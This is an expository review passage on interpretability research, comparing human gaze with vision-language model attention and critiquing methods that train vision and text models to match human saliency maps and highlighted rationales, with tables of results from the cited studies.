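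Muzellec and colleagues describe their masks as a test of both sufficiency and necessity, but they only kept the highest-ranked pixels and never hid them, so they tested only sufficiency. (Researchers make the same distinction when they test highlighted words in text.)

A small sufficient region may not include everything that matters to the network's answer. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents another way to search for the smallest sufficient set of pixels, and warns against reading the result as a map of importance. A pixel can affect the output in the full image and still be unnecessary once the search has found enough evidence elsewhere.

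## Human gaze and the attention of vision-language models

A vision-language model writes a sentence word by word and computes new attention weights over the image for each word. People also look around a picture while they describe it, so researchers can compare human gaze with model attention on the same task. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri et al., 2026) makes this comparison for six models. Its model maps are attention weights, unlike the optimized masks that gave LLaVA a negative correlation with the VQA-HAT maps.

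### Two tasks and four captioning models

An eye tracker recorded 49 students as they viewed 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. In the describe task, 22 of them described the whole scene. In the social task, the other 27 picked one person in the photograph and said what that person was paying attention to.

Christian and colleagues trained four small captioning models on the same images and captions. Each model had an encoder, which turned the image into a 14 × 14 grid of features, and a decoder, which wrote the caption. The encoder was either a convolutional network or a vision transformer. The decoder was either a transformer or an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running summary of the sentence from word to word. All four learned to describe scenes from about 414,000 captions, then learned the social task from 3,299 more. They also tested two large VLMs,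 Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, without further training.

For each word, an LSTM decoder computes one set of 196 weights, one weight per grid cell. Averaging these sets over the words of the caption gives a single map for the image. A transformer decoder has several heads in each layer, and each head computes its own set of weights. The transformer decoders in this study had four layers of eight heads, which gives 32 candidate maps per image.

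For the transformers, Christian and colleagues reported the score of the attention head that agreed best with people's gaze. They chose the head using four fifths of the images, scored it on the rest, and repeated this for each fifth, so that a chance match to the images used for selection would not inflate the score. They estimate that choosing the best head on all the images would have raised the correlation by at most 0.003. The score still describes only a model's most humanlike head, not its attention as a whole. Molmo had 784 heads to choose from and Qwen had 128, while each LSTM had only one map.

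### Shares of a low ceiling

The score is the rank correlation between a model's map and each participant's gaze map, averaged over images and participants. The human ceiling is the average correlation between two participants' gaze maps, which was only 0.272 in the social task and 0.248 in the describe task. LSTM decoders reached 81–89% of the ceiling, and transformer decoders reached 47–74%. The table also gives these percentages corrected for center bias.

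| Map | Social | Social, corrected | Describe | Describe, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM decoder | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM decoder | 81% | 66% | 83% | 63% |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer decoder | 74% | 54% | 60% | 48% |
| Transformer encoder, transformer decoder | 57% | 52% | 47% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 54% | 66% | 32% |
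| Center prior | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
| Person mask | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |
| Edges in the image | 67% | 53% | 80% | 66% |

A share of 89% sounds almost human, but a ceiling based on pairs of people is low, and the average map of many viewers would score well above it. Suppose that each person's map consists of a shared pattern plus independent individual variation, and that two people's maps correlate at ρ. The average map of m people then correlates with another person's map at

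ρ√m / √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.248 and the 21 other participants in the describe task, the formula gives about 0.47, nearly twice the ceiling. The best of the four captioning models scored 0.222, less than half the estimate. The estimate is rough because the formula is exact only for Pearson correlations.

### A central map and a person mask

The center prior is the average gaze of all participants on the other 199 images. In the describe task, it reached 94% of the ceiling, the same as Molmo and more than any of the four captioning models.

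In the social task, the person mask, which marks every person in the photograph equally, scores highest. A high score is unsurprising because viewers had to find a person before they could say what that person was attending to. A model can therefore come close to the ceiling in this task by highlighting people, whether or not it has worked out where they are looking.

To correct for center bias, Christian and colleagues used a partial correlation. If r is the correlation between the model's map and gaze, a the correlation between the model's map and the center prior, and b the correlation between gaze and the center prior, the corrected value is

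(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For the convolutional encoder with the LSTM decoder, r was 0.222 in the describe task, b was 0.233 and a was about 0.55. The formula gives 0.12, close to the 0.109 the researchers got by correcting each image separately. They corrected the ceiling in the same way.

All four captioning models still agreed with gaze after the correction, so their attention weights contain information about the particular image. But the correction shrinks the LSTM decoder's lead over the transformer decoder, and with a convolutional encoder in the describe task the lead is no longer statistically significant. Christian and colleagues also found that convolutional encoders agreed better with gaze than transformer encoders. After the correction, that advantage nearly disappears in the social task, and it reverses in the describe task with an LSTM decoder (54% against 63%).

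Molmo gains the most from the correction, after which it leads the best captioning model by 10 points in the social task and 35 in the describe task. The paper describes Molmo as about equal to that model, which has roughly a hundredth of its parameters, but this is true only of the uncorrected scores. Molmo's maps also resembled an edge map more than any other model's. In the describe task, edges alone had a higher corrected score than all four captioning models, so some of Molmo's agreement may come from visual detail that attracts both the model's attention and people's gaze. The edge map had a small advantage over the models because the researchers blurred it by the amount that gave the best match and left the models' maps unblurred.

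### How nearly uniform maps scored best

The maps from the LSTM decoders were almost flat. Christian and colleagues measured how evenly attention was spread using entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of attention in each cell. Dividing by log 196 gives a value H between 0, when one cell receives all the attention, and 1, when all cells receive the same amount. The effective number of cells is 196 to the power of H.

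| Map | H | Effective number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| People, social task | 0.552 | 18 |
| People, describe task | 0.617 | 26 |
| Transformer decoders | 0.855–0.946 | 91–148 |
| LSTM decoders | about 0.999 | about 195 |

Nearly uniform attention maps can score well against human gaze because rank correlation depends only on the order of the values, not the size of the differences. Suppose people divide their gaze among four regions in the proportions 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and a model's weights for those regions are 0.252, 0.251, 0.249 and 0.248. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1.

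An H of 0.999 means that the weights typically differ from their average by about 10%. The decoder therefore receives nearly a plain average of the whole image, with slightly more from the places where people look. The high correlation is evidence of where that small excess falls, but only weak evidence that the model depends on those places. Hiding those places and checking whether the caption changes would be a better test, but the study does not do this.

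Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps may match gaze better because they cover the places people explore before deciding what to say. Coverage cannot be the whole explanation, since a perfectly uniform map ranks no location above another and so has no rank correlation with anything. The maps' smooth, central shape probably matters more. With a convolutional encoder, the LSTM's maps correlated at 0.55 with the center prior and the transformer's at 0.35. Blurring also raised every model's score, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the ceiling.

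The two kinds of decoder also differed in how much their maps changed between tasks. For the same image, the social and describe maps correlated at 0.66 for people, about 0.75 for the LSTM decoders and 0.35 for the transformer decoders. By these figures the LSTMs are closer to people, although Christian and colleagues count the transformers' larger change as humanlike. Each model had also been trained further for the social task, so its two maps come from different versions of the model, whereas people were responding to an instruction.

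Another weakness of the decoder comparison, which the paper acknowledges, is that the transformer decoders were deeper and had more parameters. The LSTM's advantage also did not carry over to brain recordings. When the researchers used the attention maps to predict the brain activity of eight people viewing photographs, the type of encoder made a difference but the type of decoder had no overall effect. However, these people kept their eyes on the center of the screen, so their brain activity does not reflect a search of the image.

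### Scores designed for gaze

Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison with Pearson correlation and four scores from research on predicting eye movements:

- **Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS)** rescales the model's map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. Chance is 0.
- **AUC-Judd** is the probability that the map gives a higher value to a point where people looked than to another point in the same image. Chance is 0.5.
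- **Shuffled AUC** takes the other point from where people looked in a different image, as in Lai and colleagues' comparison, so a map of the center scores about 0.5.
- **Similarity (SIM)** scales both maps to add up to 1 and sums the smaller of the two values at every location. Identical maps score 1.

Bylinskii and colleagues calculated these scores for simple reference maps on their 300 photographs. The table also includes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ Q log(Q/P), where Q is the gaze map and P the prediction. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows quickly when P is close to zero where people looked.

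| Prediction | AUC-Judd | Shuffled AUC | NSS | SIM | Pearson | KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited number of viewers (estimate) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 3.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One other viewer | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.65 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 6.19 |
| Central blob | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Gaze on a different image | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 6.12 |
| Uniform map | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 2.09 |

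Whether a central blob or another person's gaze map better predicts where people look depends on the metric. The two score almost equally on AUC-Judd, partly because it hardly penalizes faint values in places where nobody looked. NSS does penalize them, and the person's map scores clearly higher on it. The blob does better on SIM and KL because one person's map is empty in many places where others looked. Shuffled AUC removes the benefit of guessing the center, but if the subject of a picture is in the middle and everyone looks at it, a map that correctly highlights it may score no better than chance.

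The LSTM decoders beat the transformer decoders with the same encoder on all five scores in both tasks. (For NSS and both kinds of AUC, Christian and colleagues used the top 5% of the averaged gaze map in place of actual fixations.) This result offers limited reassurance because none of the five scores is well suited to detecting flatness. Both kinds of AUC depend only on the order of the map's values, while NSS and Pearson correlation rescale the map, which enlarges small differences. SIM uses the actual values but penalizes flatness only lightly. In the example with four regions, the nearly flat map has a SIM of 0.652 and a completely uniform one has 0.65. On the 300 photographs, a uniform map scored 0.33, not far below the 0.38 for another person.

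### Heads that attend to faces, bodies and backgrounds

A model's attention heads can differ so much that the result depends largely on which one is chosen. Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025), in *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, trained 36 vision transformers on ImageNet, half with the usual labels and half with DINO, a self-supervised method that needs no labels. DINO gives two copies of a network different crops of the same image and trains one copy to match the other's output.

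The researchers compared the networks with 104 people who had watched a 77-second video of short scenes with human characters. For each frame, they took the highest point of an attention head's map as its "gaze" and measured its distance from each viewer's gaze throughout the video. From these distances, they calculated how much each head and each viewer deviated from the typical human pattern.

The attention of DINO networks came much closer to human gaze than that of networks of the same design trained on the same images with labels, which is good evidence that the training method affects attention. The heads of the 12-layer DINO networks were the only ones that did not differ significantly from adults without autism (p = 0.10). This is weaker evidence that their attention matches human gaze, because the test used each network's five best heads out of 72, and a non-significant difference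 does not show that two groups are the same.

Yamamoto and colleagues then grouped 144 heads from the middle and later layers of the DINO networks by how similar their maps were. Of these, 24 attended mainly to faces, 92 to whole figures and 28 to the background. The face heads were closest to human gaze, so reporting only the best head would make such a network look humanlike, while averaging all the heads would mostly measure attention to whole figures.

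Even the face heads' attention differed from human gaze. It was on faces 92% of the time, compared with 65% for adults' gaze, and on mouths far more often. In a conversation between two boys, viewers' gaze moved back and forth between them, while the heads' attention mostly stayed on the boy on the right. The networks received each frame separately and so had no information about movement. In another set of films, attention matched gaze well for drama, less well for cartoons and least well for nature documentaries.

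The face heads also picked out the one item in artificial patterns that differed from the others in color, size, shape or orientation, as people do. Three models trained directly on human gaze matched viewers' gaze well on the films but failed on these patterns.

### Where a model attends and where it predicts people will look

Researchers can also ask a vision-language model which parts of an image are worth looking at and turn its answer into a map. This map is a prediction of human gaze, and doesn't show which parts of the image the model uses for other tasks, such as answering a question. A model could predict gaze well from general knowledge of what people find interesting.

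Zhang obtained both kinds of map from the same two models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, on 4,887 photographs. With one prompt, the model had to search for an object, pointing to it if it was visible and otherwise listing the places it would examine. With the other, it had to view the image for a later memory test and list the places it would naturally look at. Zhang collected 20 answers per prompt, kept up to five points from each, and blurred the points into a map. Ten people had done each task on the same photographs.

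Zhang made the attention maps by recording the weights that linked the name of the object, or the word "remember", to the image while the model read the prompt. The table shows each map's Pearson correlations with the gaze of people doing the same task and of people doing the other one.

| Task and model | Answer, same task | Answer, other task | Attention, same task | Attention, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
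| Search, object present, Qwen | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Search, object present, Gemma | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Search, object absent, Qwen | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Search, object absent, Gemma | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Memory, object present, Qwen | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Memory, object present, Gemma | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Every map matched the gaze of people given the same task better than that of people given a different one. Center bias alone cannot produce this pattern, because a fixed central map would not change with the prompt. The high scores for visible objects mostly show that the models can locate objects, since the prompt told them to point at the object. The search for absent objects is more informative, because the models had to predict where an object such as a bottle might be.

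In that search, the answers matched gaze much better than the attention weights did. One likely reason is that the weights were recorded while the model processed the prompt, before it answered. Qwen also wrote out its reasoning before answering, for example that a bottle might stand near the table. Zhang notes that such reasoning may not accurately describe the model's computation, but it shows how knowledge about bottles and tables could lead to a humanlike answer even if the recorded weights were concentrated on other parts of the image. Zhang had also selected the layers for the attention maps by their match with gaze on 54 other images, which may have narrowed the gap.

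To isolate the effect of the task, Zhang subtracted each image's memory map from its search map, for both models and people. When the search target was absent, the differences in the models' answers correlated with the differences in people's gaze (0.31 for Qwen and 0.25 for Gemma). The models therefore shifted toward some of the same places as people, but far from all of them. People looked near the center in both tasks, while the models' answers favored the center only in the memory task.

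Zhang calls the answers competitive with those of models trained on gaze. This holds for visible objects, where a model trained on gaze from the same dataset had scored 0.68. That model scored higher when the object was absent (0.54) and in the memory task (0.59).

*Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) used the same approach with an older model, GPT-4o. The model's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.515 with human gaze, an NSS of 0.988, an AUC-Judd of 0.806 and a KL divergence of 1.766. The paper concludes that such models can identify the regions people look at without training on eye-tracking data. But on Bylinskii and colleagues' photographs, a central blob had almost the same NSS (0.92) and AUC-Judd (0.78) and a better KL divergence (1.24). The Pearson correlation is more encouraging, since the blob's was only 0.38. These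 comparisons are rough because the images and viewers were different.

### Generated gaze maps that looked more human than real ones

People's judgments of whether a map looks human are a poor substitute for recorded gaze. In *From Scene to Object*, Ke, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a vision-language model for driving scenes and trained it on drivers' gaze. They then asked 20 people with varying driving experience to judge whether each of 120 gaze maps, 60 real and 60 generated, came from a human driver.

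The judges took 88.22% of the generated maps for human, but only 55.86% of the real ones. Ke and colleagues note that the second figure is slightly above chance and conclude that people have a basic, reliable intuition about attention. Together, the two figures suggest the opposite, because the judges were right about 56% of the real maps and only 12% of the generated ones. Their overall accuracy was about 34%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

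The judges were instructed to consider whether a map fitted the reasoning of a real driver, which may explain part of this result because it favors maps that highlight obvious hazards. Real drivers also look at places that have no clear importance in hindsight, and they mostly look at the road straight ahead. The model's training countered this focus on the center by weighting some errors at the edges of the scene up to 15 times as heavily as errors in the middle.

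The generated maps correlated only moderately with real gaze, with Pearson coefficients of 0.61 in normal driving, 0.62 in dangerous situations and 0.47 in footage of accidents. Most judges can therefore find a map convincing even when it misses much of where drivers looked.

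## Training models to match human maps

Researchers can train a model so that its saliency maps agree better with people's. They hope that a model that relies on the same regions as people will also give more correct answers, especially on unfamiliar data. It is hard to show that the human maps caused an improvement, because any extra training changes a model.

### HINT, SCR and the VQA-CP test

A VQA model can often guess the answer without using the image. About 40% of questions that begin with "What sport" have the answer "tennis", so models learn to answer "tennis" whatever the picture shows, as Wu and Mooney (2019) point out in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*. The VQA-CP test ("CP" stands for "changing priors") penalizes this shortcut. Its creators grouped the questions in an existing dataset by answer and by type, using 65 types based on the opening words,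 and randomly assigned each group to training or testing. As a result, an answer that is common in training may be rare in the test.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used the VQA-HAT maps to make a model depend more on the image. Their method, HINT, starts with a trained UpDown network that uses object boxes and trains it further in three steps:

- Each box gets a human importance score, a/(a + b), where a is the average value of the human map inside the box and b the average outside. With averages of 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75.
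- Each box also gets a model importance score, the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to the box's features.
- For every pair of boxes that the model ranks in the opposite order from people, the loss grows by the difference between the model's two scores. The usual penalty for wrong answers stays in place.

Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.5% to 46.7%, even though human maps were available for only about 6% of the data. In a version trained on the standard dataset, the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and people's rose from −0.09 to 0.18.

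Applying the same ranking loss to the network's attention weights left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later layers do not have to use what the attention weights select. They masked boxes and measured how much the answer's score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradient scores but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

SCR, the method of Wu and Mooney, also targets wrong answers. In one of their examples, UpDown correctly linked the answer "banana" to the banana in the picture, but still answered "hot dog" because hot dogs were more common in training. SCR first trains the model so that the correct answer depends more on at least one of the objects people marked than on any other object. It then reduces that object's influence on the wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one.

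SCR reached 49.2% on VQA-CP with VQA-HAT maps and 48.5% without any human maps, using only objects named in the question or answer. This suggests that the human maps added little, although the automatically chosen sets contained 54% of the objects that the human maps would have selected.

### Irrelevant and random regions

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) deliberately trained HINT and SCR on the wrong regions. For the irrelevant version, they subtracted each human importance score from 1, so the least relevant boxes ranked highest. For the random versions, they drew random scores, either once or on every pass through the training data. The human regions came from VQA-HAT maps for HINT and from people's written justifications for SCR. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

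| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CP | SCR, VQA-CP | HINT, standard test | SCR, standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDown) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% | 59.4% | 61.5% |

On VQA-CP, the choice of regions made almost no difference. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from regularization, with the extra loss keeping the model from fitting the training data too closely. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to 70–76%. A model less biased toward "tennis", the usual answer in training, does better on a test where that answer is rare and worse on one where it is still common.

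They checked this explanation with a method that uses no regions. It adds a loss that pushes the scores of all answers, right or wrong, toward zero. Applied to just 1% of the training data, it reached 48.9% on VQA-CP, about the same as HINT and SCR.

VQA-CP makes such gains easy because its answer frequencies in testing are roughly the inverse of those in training. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) wrote a program that ignores the image and guesses an answer more often the rarer it was in training. It got 83% of yes-or-no questions right, compared with 43% for UpDown. HINT's original gain was also concentrated in yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose 22 points. Accuracy rose 3 points on questions with open answers and fell slightly on counting.

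With the human regions, HINT and SCR relied on relevant regions more often than the other versions did. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

### Noisy regions and the 2024 reply

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that faulty inputs hid the benefit of training on relevant regions. The detector that supplies UpDown's boxes can miss or misidentify objects. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, training UpDown to rely on that box teaches it to answer "cow" from a description of a horse.

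In experiments on GQA, only 30% of the training questions and about a quarter of the test questions came with correct descriptions of all the relevant objects. The usual method of finding relevant boxes, by their overlap with the marked region, selected 5.4 objects per question on average, of which only 2.6 also had the right content.

Reich and Schultz corrected the wrong descriptions in the training data and added missing objects. They left the detector's output in the test data unchanged, but reported separate results for questions where the detector had described all the relevant objects correctly. The table shows UpDown's accuracy on those questions, in a test where answer frequencies differ from those in the training data.

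| Training method | Original training data | Corrected training data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| Matching attention weights to relevant regions | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

With corrected data, every method beat training on answers alone, so noisy regions had hidden a benefit. For HINT and SCR, however, the benefit was less than 2 points, while correcting the data raised accuracy by 6.6 points without any region training. The relevant regions came from GQA's scene graphs, not from human attention maps. When Reich and Schultz repeated the experiment with VQA-HAT, they found no consistent benefit, although they had fewer object labels to correct the data with. Their results are stronger evidence for training on correct regions than for training on human attention.

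*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) introduced the strongest method in the table. The method trains a model to answer correctly from the important objects alone, to be uncertain when it has only the unimportant ones, and to match human importance scores. On a VQA-HAT test with changed answer frequencies, VisFIS reached 31.2% accuracy with human regions and 27.5% with random regions, compared with 28.8% for ordinary training. HINT and SCR did no better than ordinary training on the same test. The human regions therefore seem to have helped VisFIS. The 2.4-point gain over ordinary training is a fairer estimate of their benefit than the 3.7-point gain over random regions, because random regions made the model worse.

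Higher accuracy on VQA-CP does not necessarily mean that a model uses the image better. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz found that UpDown answered 36% of the questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects, and only 14% correctly while relying on them.

### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues applied the same idea to image classifiers, using the ClickMe maps. Their training method, the neural harmonizer, minimizes

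λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺‖ + cross-entropy + λ₂ Σ θ²,

where g is the classifier's gradient map for an image and h is the ClickMe map.

- **Pᵢ** is the i-th in a series of increasingly blurred and shrunken copies of a map. Comparing all the copies rewards agreement on both the general area and the details.
- **z** standardizes a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the overall size of the gradients does not matter.
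- **The plus sign** sets negative values to zero, which limits the comparison to regions of above-average importance.
- **‖ ‖** is the square root of the sum of squared differences.
- **Cross-entropy** is the usual classification loss, which is high when the correct label gets a low probability.
- **The last term** adds up the squares of the network's weights, θ, and discourages large ones. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the first and last terms.

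Suppose a human map has the values 8, 2, 1 and 1 in four cells, and the classifier's map has 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. After standardization, each map has one positive value, 1.71, but in different cells, so the distance between them is about 2.4. If the classifier's first two values were swapped, the distance would be zero, even though its values would be a tenth of the human ones.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet: VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer. They left out the map term for images without a ClickMe map. On new images, all four agreed better with people and were more accurate than the ordinary versions, though EfficientNetB0 improved only slightly. The transformer's agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement among people, and its accuracy rose by 4 points. By contrast, the most accurate ordinary classifiers had tended to agree less with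 people.

*Adversarial alignment* (2023) applied the harmonizer to more networks. For a small ConvNeXt, different settings of λ between 1 and 10 all gave 71–75% agreement and 75–76% accuracy. MaxViT, however, reached only 45% agreement, with 78.6% accuracy.

It is unclear whether the content of the ClickMe maps made the classifiers more accurate, because constraining a network's gradients might improve accuracy by itself and Fel and colleagues' main experiments include no version trained on shuffled maps. They confirmed that VGG16 and ResNet50 matched their published accuracy when trained with the same settings but without the map term. They don't report this check for the transformer, which had the largest gain in agreement with human maps.

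The timed recognition test with partly hidden images is better evidence that harmonized networks use images differently. Their accuracy followed the human pattern more closely than that of ordinary networks, although the training had not directly rewarded this.

### Fixation maps and a shuffled control

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, trained one vision transformer on human attention maps of 10,000 photographs, and another on the same maps shuffled so that each image had a different image's map. The harmonizer experiments lacked this shuffled control. The maps come from SALICON, which uses mouse movements as a substitute for eye tracking.

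Training changed only the weights of the self-attention layers, about a third of the network. One part of the loss measured the difference between the human map and the network's Attention Rollout map. The other penalized changes in the final summary that the network uses to classify an image.

On all five gaze scores, the transformer trained on the correct maps agreed better with human maps than did the original or the version trained on shuffled maps. Its accuracy was almost unchanged on ordinary, distorted and unusual photographs. The second part of the loss was meant to preserve the network's output, so this is less surprising than the title suggests.

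Knights also examined three tendencies of human attention. In the table, a preference is the difference in attention per unit area between two kinds of object. A uniform map would have an entropy of 15.61 bits.

| | People | Original network | Shuffled maps | Correct maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for people and animals over other objects | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Preference for small objects over large ones | 0.030 | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 |
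| Entropy (bits) | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 |

Training on the correct maps moved all three measures slightly closer to the human values. Training on shuffled maps produced half as large an increase in the preference for people and animals. The significance tests between networks compare only attention to people and animals, so they do not show that the remaining difference in preference is reliable. Attention to other objects also rose, from 0.30 to 0.33.

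Knights argues that imitation of the training maps cannot easily explain why the network's preference shifted from large objects to small ones, since the loss did not explicitly reward that shift. But people's maps favor small objects, so a network that learned to imitate them would show the same shift.

A similar procedure using Grad-CAM maps failed on ResNet-50. The Pearson correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that transformers are better suited to this training because their attention weights can change separately from the rest of the network. That is plausible, but there may also have been a problem with the training settings, because the loss was supposed to increase agreement with human maps and instead reduced it.

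### What the controls can show

The controls in these studies rule out different explanations, depending on how much they have in common with the human maps.

| Replacement for the human maps | What it preserves | What better results with human maps would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random or inverted regions | The images and the amount of extra training | The choice of regions matters, perhaps only because human maps favor the center |
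| Human maps of other images | Center bias and the typical shape of human maps | Information about the particular image matters |
| Maps from a program that predicts gaze | Much of the information about what stands out in the image | People's attention adds something that the program misses |
| Object outlines | The location and shape of the object | People's choice of parts or surroundings matters |

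HINT and SCR did no better on VQA-CP with human regions than with random or inverted ones, so their gains there cannot be credited to the human maps. Knights' transformer outperformed its shuffled control mainly in agreement with human maps, which is what the training rewarded. This shows that the network learned something about individual images from the maps, but not that it classifies images better as a result. Similarly, for the VLM that Sarch and colleagues trained on gaze, shuffled fixations reduced agreement with people but not accuracy.

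Two studies used stricter comparisons and found that models performed better when trained with human data. *GazeAct* (2026) trained robots to handle objects, using the operator's gaze as a target for the model's attention. The robots succeeded more often on every task with real gaze than with uniform maps, central maps or maps from a saliency program. *CYBORG* (2021) trained networks to detect artificially generated faces. Networks trained to match regions that people had marked did better than those given segmentation masks or seven times as much training data. Both results suggest that, at least for these tasks, human maps can contain useful information beyond the location of objects.

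### When the reference becomes the target

If an ordinary classifier's saliency map resembles a human map, the resemblance is some evidence that the classifier and people rely on the same regions, because training did not directly reward it. Once training rewards the resemblance, it is no longer independent evidence, because the network can lower the loss either by relying more on the regions marked in the human map or by changing its own map while still using much the same information as before.

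Several results show that a model's maps can change without a corresponding change in its behavior. Training UpDown's attention weights to match people's maps did not improve its accuracy on VQA-CP. The harmonizer more than doubled the transformer's gradient agreement with people but left its Attention Rollout score almost unchanged. In Knights' experiment, the Rollout maps changed while classification accuracy stayed the same. The network may have used different regions to reach the same answers, or the maps may have changed without a matching change in the evidence it used. Masking tests before and after training could help distinguish these possibilities.

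Agreement on new images shows that the network learned a general rule for producing humanlike maps, but not that the maps are faithful. Fel and colleagues' check against the Clicktionary maps has this limitation, because it uses the same kind of gradient map that the training altered.

Ying and colleagues measured how plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy are related, using the questions and masks from CLEVR-XAI. The model answered correctly about 90% of the time when an explanation was both highly faithful and highly plausible, but about 12.5% of the time when the explanation was faithful but implausible. For unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy. VisFIS raised accuracy on the shifted test from 36.8% to 43.8%, even though it lowered the explanations' average rank correlation with the correct regions from 0.29 to 0.23.

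Humanlike maps can also increase people's trust in a model that performs no better. Selvaraju and colleagues applied HINT to image captioning and asked 42 people to compare the resulting maps with those of the original model. Participants found the HINT model more reasonable in 49.9% of the comparisons and the original in 33.1%. Yet the standard score for caption quality rose only from 0.90 to 0.92 on one test and fell by 0.02 on another. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that HINT makes the model more trustworthy, but the participants were judging maps that the model had been trained to make more humanlike.

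## Human-highlighted words as the reference for text models

Researchers evaluate explanations of text models in much the same way as saliency maps. The explanation scores each word or selects a few, and the reference is a rationale, the words that a person highlighted. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combines seven such datasets into a benchmark. The benchmark compares a model's words with the human ones and also has two measures that need no human reference.

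### Overlap with human rationales in ERASER

The texts range from pairs of short sentences to medical articles of almost 5,000 words. For models that select words, ERASER reports an F1 score, which combines the share of selected words that people highlighted with the share of highlighted words that the model selected. A second score counts a selected passage as correct if its IoU with a human-highlighted passage exceeds 0.5. For models that score every word, the benchmark ranks the words by score and measures the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the highlighted words rank near the top.

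The human ceiling varies with the dataset. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, one person's F1 score against the majority of three was 0.80. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages it was 0.62. Both figures are somewhat too high, because each person's highlights also count toward the majority.

Annotation instructions can make a rationale incomplete. When the first sentence in an e-SNLI pair neither implied nor contradicted the second, annotators could highlight words only in the second, although the judgment depends on both. A model that correctly uses the first sentence therefore loses points. People may also stop after highlighting enough evidence to justify a label, so DeYoung and colleagues collected new annotations marking *all* the evidence for some of the datasets.

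Some of the models first select words and then classify the text from those words alone. On e-SNLI, training one such model on human rationales raised its F1 agreement with people from 0.379 to 0.692, but its classification score rose only from 0.903 to 0.917. DeYoung and colleagues consider these models faithful by design, since the classifier never receives the other words. However, the part that selects the words receives the whole text, so it could infer the label from words it leaves out and encode that label in its selection.

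### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives its predicted label for the text x, and let r be the selected words. ERASER's two measures of faithfulness are

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r), which should be high;
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone), which should be low.

Suppose a model gives the sentence "The film is slow but moving and beautifully acted" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and a person highlights "moving", "beautifully" and "acted". The table shows possible results for three selections.

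| Selected words | F1 with the person | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| moving, beautifully, acted | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The word "moving" is nearly sufficient for the label but not comprehensive, because "beautifully acted" still supports the label when "moving" is removed. The same happens with images that contain several regions that are each sufficient. Removing "slow" makes the model more confident in the label, so the comprehensiveness of "slow" is negative.

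If a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They adapted this procedure from a test for saliency maps. Both measures are still used on large language models. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removes or keeps the top 10% to 50% of words.

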